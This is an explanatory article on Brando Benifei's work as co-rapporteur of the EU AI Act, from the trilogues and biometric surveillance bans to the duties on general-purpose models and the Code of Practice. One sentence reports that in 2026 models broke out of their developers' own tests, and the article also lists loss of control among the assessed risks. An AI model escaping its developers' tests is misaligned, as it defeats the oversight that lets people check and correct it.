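# Brando Benifei and the EU AI Act: his role as co-rapporteur and his positions

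## Who is Brando Benifei, and what does a co-rapporteur do?

Brando Benifei, born in La Spezia in 1986, is an Italian politician of the centre-left Partito Democratico. He has been a member of the European Parliament since 2014 and sits with the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D). He is known mainly for negotiating the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, on the Parliament's behalf. He spent his first term on the employment committee and moved to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) in 2019. In 2020 he also joined a temporary special committee on AI. According to the European Commission's official biography, *Brando Benifei*, he was a shadow rapporteur there, the member who follows a report for one political group while a member of another group drafts it. He also headed his party's delegation in the Parliament.

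In *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (2025), an article for an Italian law journal, Benifei credits the special committee with giving the Parliament a cohesive political base for the legislation that followed. The committee's final report, approved in 2022, called for a ban on practices incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and for fair conditions for small European firms. Benifei has presented the AI Act in similar terms ever since, as a law meant both to protect fundamental rights and to give small firms fair conditions.

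The Act sorts AI by the harm it could do. It bans some uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure or parts of policing, are legal, but their makers must assess and reduce risks, keep logs and ensure human oversight. Lighter transparency rules cover things like deepfakes, which must be labelled. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and the most powerful of these face extra requirements because of the large-scale harm, or "systemic risk", they could cause. This outline follows the European Parliament's press release on the final vote of March 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Benifei's co-rapporteur, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, told Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali (2024), in *Meet the Europeans behind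 the world's first AI regulation*, that the lawmakers had deliberately left the list of high-risk uses open so that new ones could be added later.

### What a rapporteur controls

EU laws start with a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then both approve the same text. In the Parliament, the proposal goes to a committee. The Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020), the guide current when the AI Act arrived, describes the next steps. The committee, usually through the political groups' coordinators, allocates the file to one group, which nominates a rapporteur to draw up the report. The other groups may appoint shadow rapporteurs.

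The rapporteur's first power is to write the draft report, which proposes changes to the Commission's text for everyone else to respond to. Other members table their own amendments, and the rapporteur tries to merge the competing versions into compromises that a majority can accept. The rapporteur therefore chooses the wording that the groups argue over. IAPP's *Co-rapporteurs work toward European Parliament's AI Act position*, a news item from the privacy professionals' association, reports that Benifei and Tudorache circulated new wording before a political meeting meant to settle the Parliament's position. It covered central issues, including the definition of AI, the law's scope, the classification of high-risk systems and the list of banned practices.

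The Parliament then needs a negotiating mandate, the text its team takes into talks with the Council. A committee can use its own report as the mandate unless a tenth of the Parliament's members ask for a vote of the full house, known as the plenary. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, counts 187 committee mandates in the 2019–2024 term. Members challenged 20 of them, none successfully. For the AI Act, the plenary voted on the text of the mandate itself.

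The talks take place in trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. The rapporteur leads the Parliament's team, but a committee chair or vice-chair presides over it, and shadow rapporteurs from any political group that wants to take part also attend. According to Del Monte, the negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for any provisional compromise. Staff usually handle the technical points and leave the political ones to the politicians, though the two are often hard to separate. After each trilogue, the rapporteur or the chair must report back to the committee. The committee accepts or rejects any deal in a single vote before it goes to plenary. Members can in principle still table amendments there, but passing any would reopen the negotiation with the Council.

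A rapporteur has a lot of influence over wording but can decide very little alone. Benifei needed votes from well outside his own group. In his 2025 article, he recalls having to hold together a broad and politically mixed majority, in which some groups wanted simpler rules and economic growth while others wanted explicit bans. He says they found common ground on legal clarity and proportionality. The mandate also limited him, since it gave his team a position to defend and colleagues could judge the result against it, but it did not guarantee that result. Speaking about biometric surveillance to Baccini (2024), in *Benifei*, he called the final text a victory for the Parliament but conceded that it fell short of the total ban the Parliament had voted for.

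### Why the Act had two committees and two rapporteurs

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Parliament then spent seven months arguing over which committee should handle it. IMCO was to lead alone, but several other committees objected. By mid-October, the Parliament's own negotiations had not begun, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021). On 1 December the leaders of the political groups split the lead between IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), as Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported the next day.

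Both committees had a plausible claim because the Commission had based its proposal on two EU treaty articles, one on the internal market and one on the protection of personal data, and the text covered both products on sale and cameras used by police. Under the settlement, the committees deliberated and voted jointly, with one rapporteur each: Benifei for IMCO and Tudorache, a former Romanian interior minister from the liberal Renew Europe group, for LIBE.

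The two co-rapporteurs did not control the whole text. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) reported that seven committees were working on the file by March 2022. The legal affairs committee had exclusive competence over some parts, including transparency requirements and the rules on human supervision, and four more committees could give opinions.

It is harder to tell how Benifei and Tudorache divided the work. Both are named on the 2022 draft and on the report that the European Parliament (2023) issued in May 2023, so differences between them have to be inferred from their public statements. Their first statements differed little. In the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an announcement of the first joint meeting on 25 January, Benifei spoke of safe systems, public trust and help for small companies, and Tudorache spoke of balancing fundamental rights against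 competitiveness.

Benifei's party leaned more towards civil liberties than Tudorache's, although Benifei represented the internal market committee and Tudorache the civil liberties committee. In spring 2023, Biometric Update's *EU pols divided on AI Act as deadline nears*, drawing on the EU Observer, described members of Tudorache's Renew group and the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) as unenthusiastic about some of the proposed bans, which Benifei's Socialists and the Greens viewed more favourably. By then, Benifei had long publicly supported banning remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other features) in publicly accessible spaces.

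When the committees debated the draft in May 2022, though, it was Tudorache who urged colleagues to outlaw predictive policing. He also defended the widest possible definition of AI against governments that wanted to exempt some kinds. Benifei used the same debate to announce that he would seek an assessment of the effects on vulnerable people, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. Their emphasis differed in a similar way in late 2023. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Benifei warned that the Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement", while Tudorache said the Parliament's position on police exceptions had not moved and also argued for enforcement at EU level alongside the national authorities.

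### From the draft report to the mandate

The European Parliament's draft report (2022), dated 20 April, came almost exactly a year after the Commission's proposal and ran to 161 pages. In their explanatory statement, the co-rapporteurs wrote that it contained the points on which they "could easily agree", and these went beyond technical matters. They proposed a ban on predictive policing, which they considered a breach of the presumption of innocence. They expanded the high-risk list to include systems that influence votes, sort patients for treatment or decide who can get health and life insurance. Public authorities would have to register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, and the Commission would gain powers to intervene when an infringement affected three or more countries.

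The two co-rapporteurs left out of their draft what they could not easily agree on. IAPP's *MEPs finalized draft artificial intelligence proposal*, relaying a report by the news site Euractiv, listed biometric recognition and regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing new systems) among the unresolved topics. In *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*, the digital rights network EDRi quickly noted that biometric recognition was missing and pointed to Benifei's own support for a ban. Because the draft was a joint one, it did not address the issue with which he was most closely associated, and the ban had to come in through amendments, which several S&D members promised at the May debate. At the same debate, Axel Voss of the centre-right EPP feared that the rules would hold back AI development, and Deirdre Clune, from the same group, wanted some definitions rewritten.

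The groups then bargained for a year, during which ChatGPT appeared and shifted the debate. The May 2023 text added duties for makers of "foundation models", the Parliament's term at the time for general-purpose models, which the Commission's proposal had not covered. It also narrowed the high-risk category by requiring that a system pose a "significant" risk. The groups left the ban on biometric identification, which the EPP opposed, out of the compromise and for a separate vote. In Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support*, Benifei said he wanted a large majority in plenary to enter the talks with "a strong and clear mandate".

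The two committees adopted the draft mandate on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release of that day. The plenary adopted it on 14 June with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*. The first trilogue began the same evening.

### The trilogue of December 2023

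Further trilogues took place in July, September and October. The last began at about 3:30 pm on Wednesday 6 December. Minutes earlier, Benifei had spoken by video link from the Council to an event organised by the news site Eunews. *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) reported that he expressed "moderate optimism" but was not certain that this meeting would be decisive. He said the core of the law was settled, but the Parliament and the governments still disagreed on safety checks for the most powerful models and safeguards on surveillance.

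After 22 hours of talks that ran through the night and well into Thursday, the negotiators had agreed in principle on foundation models but not on what police forces could do with AI. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, announced a pause until nine o'clock on Friday morning, and the negotiators reached a deal late that night. Breton (2023), in *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, put the length of the final round at 37 hours. Other accounts range from 36 to nearly 40, probably because of rounding and different ideas of when the meeting ended. The Economist's *Europe, a laggard in AI, seizes the lead in its regulation* puts the end of the meeting in the early hours of Saturday.

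Benifei said, "It was long and intense, but the effort was worth it," in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release announcing the deal. Two months later, Tudorache joked that they had not deserved to suffer so much.

Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the talks for Euractiv, told Hendrix (2023), in *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that some of his sources were too exhausted to recall details they had discussed twelve hours before. When the negotiators announced the deal, they had no agreed text for some articles. Bertuzzi expected at least four more weeks of technical work and warned that substantive political points could still change during it. Advisers do much of this kind of work. Benifei's adviser, Laura Caroli, worked for him for ten years and, according to Tech Policy Press' *Laura Caroli*, co-led the negotiations on the Act at technical level.

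Benifei's 2025 account of the talks focuses on the governments' resistance. He says the Council worried that the law would restrict public authorities in security matters, and that duties on general-purpose models would penalise European developers. The Parliament wanted a strong European authority to keep enforcement consistent. It got the AI Office, a body inside the Commission, which Benifei calls a first step. He took part in the talks and has an interest in defending the result, and his statement that the Parliament firmly rejected demands for broad exceptions to the bans is slightly at odds with his admission in 2024 that it had to accept some.

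The governments endorsed the agreement on 2 February 2024. IMCO and LIBE approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions (Baccini, 2024, *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*; Agence Europe, *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*). On 13 March the plenary passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The majority held despite any concessions made in December. Compared with the vote on the mandate nine months earlier, support had grown by 24 votes and opposition by 18, while abstentions had fallen by almost half.

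The Parliament Magazine named Benifei and Tudorache joint "MEP of the Mandate" in the same month. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and, according to the European Commission, entered into force on 1 August.

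## What did he seek on biometric surveillance and fundamental rights, and what did he get?

Benifei at first supported the Commission's proposed ban on facial recognition in public places. He thought its exceptions were too wide but did not ask for a total ban. In autumn 2021, a week before a plenary vote on AI in criminal law, he joined a panel debate organised by the Greens. *Resistance to biometric mass surveillance is growing*, a press release from Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member of the Parliament, quotes Benifei warning of "massive abuses" in countries where the rule of law and the separation of powers might not be fully respected. The EU's own data protection authorities had already gone further in June 2021 by calling for a general ban, as SpaceDaily reported.

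He had moved to that position by the time he co-hosted an event in the Parliament with other members and some 20 campaign groups, while the Parliament was still working out its own text. According to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, Benifei said the Commission's ban had gaps because it did not cover private spaces or searches of recorded footage and made exceptions for some criminal investigations. He promised to do his best to get "a complete ban in the Parliament", and said the public needed to know it was being defended against "control and fake security pushed by the governments".

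In both speeches, he argued mainly about state power and who might misuse it. Other speakers at these events discussed the effect on protest. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned in 2021 of "chilling effects", and Breyer argued at the later event that people who constantly feel watched cannot stand up freely for their rights. In the draft report they signed in April 2022, Benifei and Tudorache gave discrimination as a reason to ban predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime or estimate who will commit it.

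The proposed ban on predictive policing covered only "individualised risk assessments", according to Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*. It did not cover software that forecasts where crime will happen. The digital rights group EDRi objected to this and to the absence of bans on emotion recognition and discriminatory biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their physical features). Access Now, another digital rights group, welcomed the ban on predictive policing in *EU Parliament's draft of AI Act* but wanted more protection for people's rights.

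### Three versions of the ban

Other members filled most of these gaps over the following year and added the missing ban on remote biometric identification. The EPP lost the separate vote on that ban in May 2023, when the European Parliament's two lead committees backed it by 57 votes to 36, with 10 abstentions. The EPP lost again in June, when the plenary adopted the ban without exceptions. The table compares the Commission's wording and the Parliament's, both printed in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023), with the law as finally adopted.

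| Practice | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live ("real-time") identification in public places | Ban on police use, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban on police use, with three exceptions, mostly narrower |
| Identification from recordings ("post") | No ban; high-risk rules | Ban, except for police investigating a serious crime already committed, with a court's approval | No ban; high-risk rules, and police usually need approval to search for a suspect |
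| Predictive policing | No ban; high-risk rules | Ban on predictions based on profiling, personality traits, location or past offences | Ban only where a prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Emotion recognition | No ban; duty to inform people, high-risk rules for police and border use | Ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
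| Biometric categorisation | No ban; duty to inform people | Ban for sensitive or protected characteristics, except in therapy with consent | Ban on inferring race, religion, politics, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption for law enforcement |
| Untargeted scraping of face images | No ban | Ban | Ban |

Suppose police expect a man wanted for armed robbery to pass through a railway station and want to use its cameras to compare every face with his photograph.

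Under the Commission's proposal they could do this if their country had passed a law allowing it. The crime had to be on the list used for the European arrest warrant, which includes armed robbery, and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or an independent administrative authority had to approve the search first. But in an urgent case the police could begin at once and ask for approval during or after the search, with no deadline.

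The Parliament's text banned the live search, whatever the crime. The company running the station couldn't do one either, since the ban covered private operators and privately owned places open to the public. Police could search the recordings later with a court's approval, but only for crimes on a short list in the EU treaties, such as terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime. That list might not have covered a robber acting alone.

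The final law allows the live search again, provided national law also allows it. According to *Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, police can use it to find a suspect only if the offence appears in the Act's Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Armed robbery is one of the annex's 16 entries. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a judge or an independent administrative authority must approve the search, and the police must limit it in time, place and the people they are looking for. In an emergency they can start first, but must request approval within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

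If the man were wanted for arson, the live search would be illegal, because arson is on the arrest-warrant list but not in Annex II. The police could still run the station's recordings through the software the next day. The final ban also no longer applies to the station company, whose use of face recognition falls under the EU's general data protection rules. Benifei had identified both recordings and private use as loopholes in the Commission's text. The final law reopened both, although it added an approval procedure for police searches of recordings.

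### What the governments asked for in December 2023

From the start, the national governments had wanted to give police more freedom to use live biometric identification. Their common position of December 2022 extended its use to threats against critical infrastructure and health, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. The position also allowed it for any offence carrying at least five years in prison and excluded border areas from the definition of a public place, as Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate* reported.

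By September 2023, Benifei was naming biometric surveillance and generative AI's use of copyrighted material as the two largest remaining disputes. Akin Gump's *Differing Views on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance in the EU AI Act* (2023) adds that France and other countries wanted an exemption for national security. In October, rights organisations wrote to both co-rapporteurs. Their open letter, Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), reminded them that it was their responsibility to resist pressure to weaken the text.

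On 15 November Benifei said that the Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights and privacy, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*. But three weeks later, at a Eunews event just before the final round of negotiations, he said that the Parliament had to "find common ground" with the governments and make "some openings" to the exceptions they wanted (Eunews, 2023). His condition was independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself". By then the total ban was probably already lost, and he was negotiating over who would supervise the police.

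In *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Henning published a leaked list of what the governments were still asking for during the talks. The governments wanted to let police sort people by ethnicity, religion or political opinion where this had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. They wanted emotion recognition banned only at work and in education. For searches of recorded footage, they offered a duty to notify the authorities, with no court involved. They would have banned predictive policing only where someone was put under investigation solely because of a computer's prediction, without reasonable suspicion or meaningful human assessment.

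Henning, drawing on reporting by Euractiv, writes that Tudorache supported the governments' demands for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the president of Benifei's group. Her party was in government in Spain, which chaired the governments' side of the talks and wanted them to succeed. Benifei reportedly opposed the demands. The Parliament's team eventually drew up counter-demands with more bans.

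The leaked list can be compared with the law, though no public record shows which concessions were exchanged for which. The governments had proposed 19 entries for the list of crimes that could justify a live search for a suspect. The law has 16, leaving out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. The deadline for seeking approval in an emergency fell from 48 hours to 24. The leaked list would have let police postpone the fundamental rights assessment in urgent cases, but the law does not. The Parliament also made searches of recordings subject to approval. The ban on predictive policing covers the risk assessment itself, which is more than the governments had offered.

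In return, the governments got the exceptions for live identification, and their version of the emotion recognition ban survived almost word for word. National security stayed entirely outside the law's scope. Police also gained an emergency procedure for using high-risk tools that have not yet passed their checks, which Baccini counted among the most substantial exceptions. The published ban on biometric categorisation, reproduced in the European Union's *Article 5* (2024), does not cover "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", although first reports suggested that the Parliament had won on this issue.

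When the deal was announced, Benifei credited the "resilience" of the European Parliament with keeping rights and freedoms at the centre of AI's development.

### Do the exceptions swallow the ban?

Rights groups disagreed with him at once. The campaign coalition Reclaim Your Face argued in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the law would set the EU's first conditions for using these systems and leave most of the dangerous practices legal. In *EU*, a statement on the deal, Amnesty International accused the three institutions of having "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". EDRi (2023) was milder, acknowledging that the negotiators had won some protections, but thought the Act had not lived up to its potential to put people first.

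These statements reflect a worry that a narrow exception gives governments a legal basis they did not have before. An opinion article on Euronews (2023) had pointed to Serbia, whose government twice tried to legalise thousands of Huawei cameras with face recognition by using the exceptions in the Commission's draft. Patrick Breyer made a similar argument about scale, writing that more than 6,000 people are wanted under European arrest warrants for offences listed in the Act, so a government could justify permanent live surveillance of any public place. That would be hard to reconcile with the law's limits on time, place and persons, and a judge who applied them properly should refuse, though the objection is stronger in countries where judges are weak.

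The governments' case is clearest in the situations they listed, such as an abducted child, an imminent attack or a murder suspect on the run, where a total ban would have kept police from using a live search. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who wanted a ban, acknowledged at the event Benifei co-hosted that governments wanted these tools for what they called "good causes", but she doubted that their use would stay limited to those causes.

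Benifei gave his fullest reply in his March 2024 interview with Baccini. He said that only a magistrate could activate the exceptions, under the supervision of the data protection authority and with immediate notification. Police could never use the terrorism exception to look for potential terrorists, he said, because an attack had to have already happened or be certain and imminent. He added that any abuse would be obvious and the courts could stop it.

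The law is somewhat looser than this. An independent administrative authority can give the approval instead of a magistrate. The terrorism exception covers present threats and those that are "genuine and foreseeable", so an attack need not be imminent. The word "foreseeable" comes from the governments' leaked list.

The rules on biometric searches of recorded footage also loosened after the December 2023 deal. The European Parliament announced that month that police could use these searches only to find someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The final text refers to "a criminal offence", without "serious", and requires no approval when police are first trying to identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. Hahn protested in January 2024 that the drafting allowed searches without court approval, which the December deal had not, according to Biometric Update's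 *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*. Breyer gave graffiti and trespassing by homeless people as examples of offences that could now lead to a search.

Benifei also claimed that the final text was much closer to the Parliament's position than to the Council's. This is true of the number of bans, since the law has some version of bans on predictive policing, emotion recognition, categorisation and scraping, none of which the Commission had proposed. The claim is wrong on live identification, his best-known cause, because the law keeps the structure of the governments' December list, with fewer crimes and tighter deadlines. Some of the narrowing may have come earlier, since that part of the list already reflected discussions with the Parliament. The legal scholar Douwe Korff's description of the result as an "in-principle prohibition", reported in Biometric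 Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, seems about right.

Benifei largely got what he asked for in 2021, a ban with narrower exceptions. He later promised a complete ban, covering public and private, live and recorded, but achieved it for none of these. His 2021 argument still applies, because the safeguards depend on national judges and authorities, and he was most worried about countries where these might not be independent. The governments' own list would have let the Commission open inquiries into how countries used live identification. Article 5 only requires the Commission to publish annual reports, so it otherwise has just its ordinary powers to enforce EU law.

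Benifei told Baccini that Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, would have to stop experiments with live biometric cameras once the bans took effect. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A year later, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported no known enforcement action over any of the prohibited practices and described enforcement powers as scattered among many authorities. In a podcast interview written up by Mukherjee, Benifei called enforcement of the bans, including the one on "unlimited use of biometric cameras", one of the first challenges of implementation.

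### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The assessment that Benifei had announced in May 2022 became Article 29a of the mandate the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The article would have required any organisation, public or private, to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before first using it in areas such as hiring, education or policing. Only systems for managing critical infrastructure were exempt.

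The assessment had to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to marginalised people, and set out a detailed plan for reducing the harm. An organisation that could not produce such a plan could not use the system. Organisations other than small and medium-sized firms also had to notify the national authority and, as far as possible, involve representatives of the people affected, such as equality bodies or trade unions, and give them six weeks to respond.

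Article 27 of the final law keeps the assessment but requires it of far fewer organisations. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The European Parliament presented the inclusion of banking and insurance as a success for its negotiators, but its mandate had extended the duty to the whole private sector. Under the Parliament's text, a private retailer that uses AI to sort job applications would have had to carry out the assessment. The final law exempts the retailer, but a public hospital using the same software must do the assessment once the high-risk rules apply.

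The assessment itself is also less demanding. An organisation must describe how, how often and on whom it will use the system, the likely harms, the human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard form. Article 27 does not require it to consult the people affected. Benifei got an assessment that was missing from the original proposal, but he lost the rule that would have barred an organisation from using a system if it had no plan to reduce the risks.

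## What did he want from makers of general-purpose AI, and has it held?

The Commission's 2021 proposal, published nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk because its maker sold it for that use, and the maker had to test and document it with that use in mind. A large language model doesn't fit this scheme well. The same model can summarise a contract, write a poem or rank job applicants, and the company that trained it may never learn which of these its users ask for. Because such a model has no single purpose to classify, the proposal set no duties for the company that trained it.

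The national governments addressed the gap first. Their common position of December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide later how they would apply. The Parliament's mandate of June 2023 would have put the duties in the law itself, in a new Article 28b on foundation models.

Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law before releasing a foundation model. They would also have had to train it only on data checked for bias and unsuitable sources, write instructions for the companies building on it, and register it in an EU database. Makers of generative models, which produce text, images, sound or video, would have had further duties, including safeguards against illegal content and a public summary of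 the copyrighted material used in training. The rules would have applied to foundation models of every size, including open-source ones.

The Parliament put these duties on the developer because downstream companies often can't do the work themselves. Suppose a ten-person firm in Turin builds a recruitment tool on an American model. The Act makes the firm responsible for a high-risk system, so it has to deal with bias in the tool's results. But it has never seen the data behind the model and has little hope of negotiating better terms with the developer. The Parliament made this argument in the preamble to its mandate, citing the downstream company's lack of control and the imbalance of power. The argument fits Benifei's wider case that the Act gives small European firms fair conditions, and he returned to the problem of downstream companies in 2025. The mandate would have added duties for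 the developer without removing the Turin firm's own.

### Codes of conduct or binding duties

By late October 2023 the negotiators were close to agreeing on a tiered system, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Then France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules on foundation models. On 10 November the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting over this objection. About a week later the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities, its limits and how they had tested it. They would face no penalties at first, but the EU could add sanctions later if companies broke their codes.

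The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI because the risk lies in how people use it. They also feared that untested rules would hold back Europe's few developers of large models, chiefly Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Their argument has some merit, since much of the harm a general-purpose model can do comes through a particular application, and a fixed list of tests written in 2023 could have become outdated. But regulating only uses would leave the Turin firm with the whole burden. It would also miss harm that starts with the model before anyone has built a product on it, as happened in 2026, when models broke out of their developers' own tests.

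Benifei was now opposing the governments of the EU's two largest member states and of his own country, where his party was out of power. He and the rest of the Parliament's team kept insisting on binding duties. The dispute was still unresolved when the final trilogue began on 6 December, and the negotiators settled it in principle during the first long session.

The settlement has two tiers. Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give downstream companies the information they need to use the model properly, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them (including by trying to make them misbehave),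 assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

Compared with the mandate, the biggest loss is that only the second group has to assess and reduce risks. The Act also lacks the mandate's separate duty on data governance. A provider must document the data it trained on, but Article 53 does not stop it from using badly chosen data. The training summary, however, now covers all training content, not just copyrighted works. In a 2024 interview with the public affairs consultancy Publyon, Benifei saw no need for new copyright legislation at that stage but warned that "the devil lies in the details" of the summaries. He said the EU might have to revise the rules if they turned out not to protect creators.

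The Act also kept the three governments' codes, but in a different role. It provides for a Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they are meeting their legal duties. A company that refuses to sign still has those duties and must show compliance another way.

### Which models count as the most powerful?

Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation on two decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A chip performing a million billion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold, while 10,000 such chips working together at full speed would need less than twelve days.

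By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model twice as large trained on the same text needs about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

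This measure is useful because a developer can calculate it before training ends, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is only a proxy for ability, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. The Act therefore lets a provider above the threshold argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can lead to such a designation, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

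### The Code of Practice

The Act left most of the detail to the Code. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks, and the Code sets out which risks they must assess, how thoroughly, and with what outside checks. Independent experts wrote the Code in a process run by the AI Office, with almost a thousand participants. Benifei followed the drafting as co-chair of the Parliament's working group on the Act. After the group's first meeting with the AI Office, on 24 October 2024, he told Bertuzzi (2024) that missteps at this stage might be "disastrous" (*European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act’s early days*). The lawmakers asked for the list of participants and for a chance to comment on the first draft.

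That draft came out in mid-November. On 12 December Benifei told the IMCO committee that some of the draft's measures needed clarifying and strengthening, according to Stieffatre's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. He wanted providers to share enough information for others to assess a model's biases and its compliance with data protection law. His working group also asked for a clearer method for deciding what counts as a systemic risk, and for a requirement that an independent expert assess the risks and the provider's measures against them.

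Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reported that he still had "serious concerns" about the second draft in his report to IMCO on 17 February 2025. These were about the transparency of training data and downstream companies' access to it, both questions of how much the Code would make companies disclose.

The third draft, published that month, divided systemic risks into two lists. Signatories had to assess the risks on the first list, such as loss of control and help with building weapons of mass destruction. They could also consider the risks on the second, which included threats to fundamental rights and democracy. An earlier draft had put large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list.

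Benifei and other members who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to express "grave concern". According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they objected that assessing and reducing "various risks to fundamental rights and democracy is now suddenly entirely voluntary", which they said the negotiators had never intended. They warned that a provider might adopt extreme political positions, or that its model might help foreign interference, electoral manipulation or discrimination. They called it undemocratic for a code of practice to narrow a text the Parliament and governments had agreed, and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

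Both sides could find support in the Act's definition of systemic risk. It includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, which helps the letter's case. But it also limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Biased software discriminated against people long before large language models existed, so one can reasonably doubt that discrimination is specific to the most capable ones. The members' statement about their intentions is useful evidence because they helped negotiate the Act, but they were also parties to the dispute, and the Act's text, not their statement, binds providers.

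The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, after missing its May deadline. Benifei and Michael McNamara, the Irish liberal who co-chairs the working group, welcomed it as a compromise and "a necessary first layer of protection" but worried about how it would work in practice, according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. This was a marked change of tone from a letter that had raised the possibility of rejecting it.

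The final text had moved only part of the way towards the letter. It requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights are not among the four, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to those rights and to society, and must treat any they identify in the same way. The provider judges whether it has found any. A company that concludes its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination must explain that conclusion to the AI Office, which can challenge it.

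Benifei's earlier requests were met to about the same extent. The Code requires outside evaluators for the most powerful models, except where a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or where the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. Downstream companies learn in general terms what kinds of data a model was trained on and where they came from. Most of the detail on how the provider selected the data and checked them for bias goes only to the authorities, and only if they ask. The Turin firm would still find it hard to trace the source of a bias in its recruitment tool.

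### The case for a lighter code

Meta, the owner of Facebook, found even this version too strict and refused to sign. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported Meta's view that the Code would hold back new products and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". Meta also said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Benifei had complained of nearly the opposite in March, that the drafts fell short of the Act. Meta has a point on outside testing, because Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but does not require outsiders to do it.

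The Commission had a practical reason for restraint, since a voluntary code is useful only if companies sign it. It offered signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, while Elon Musk's AI company accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A stricter code might have had fewer signatories.

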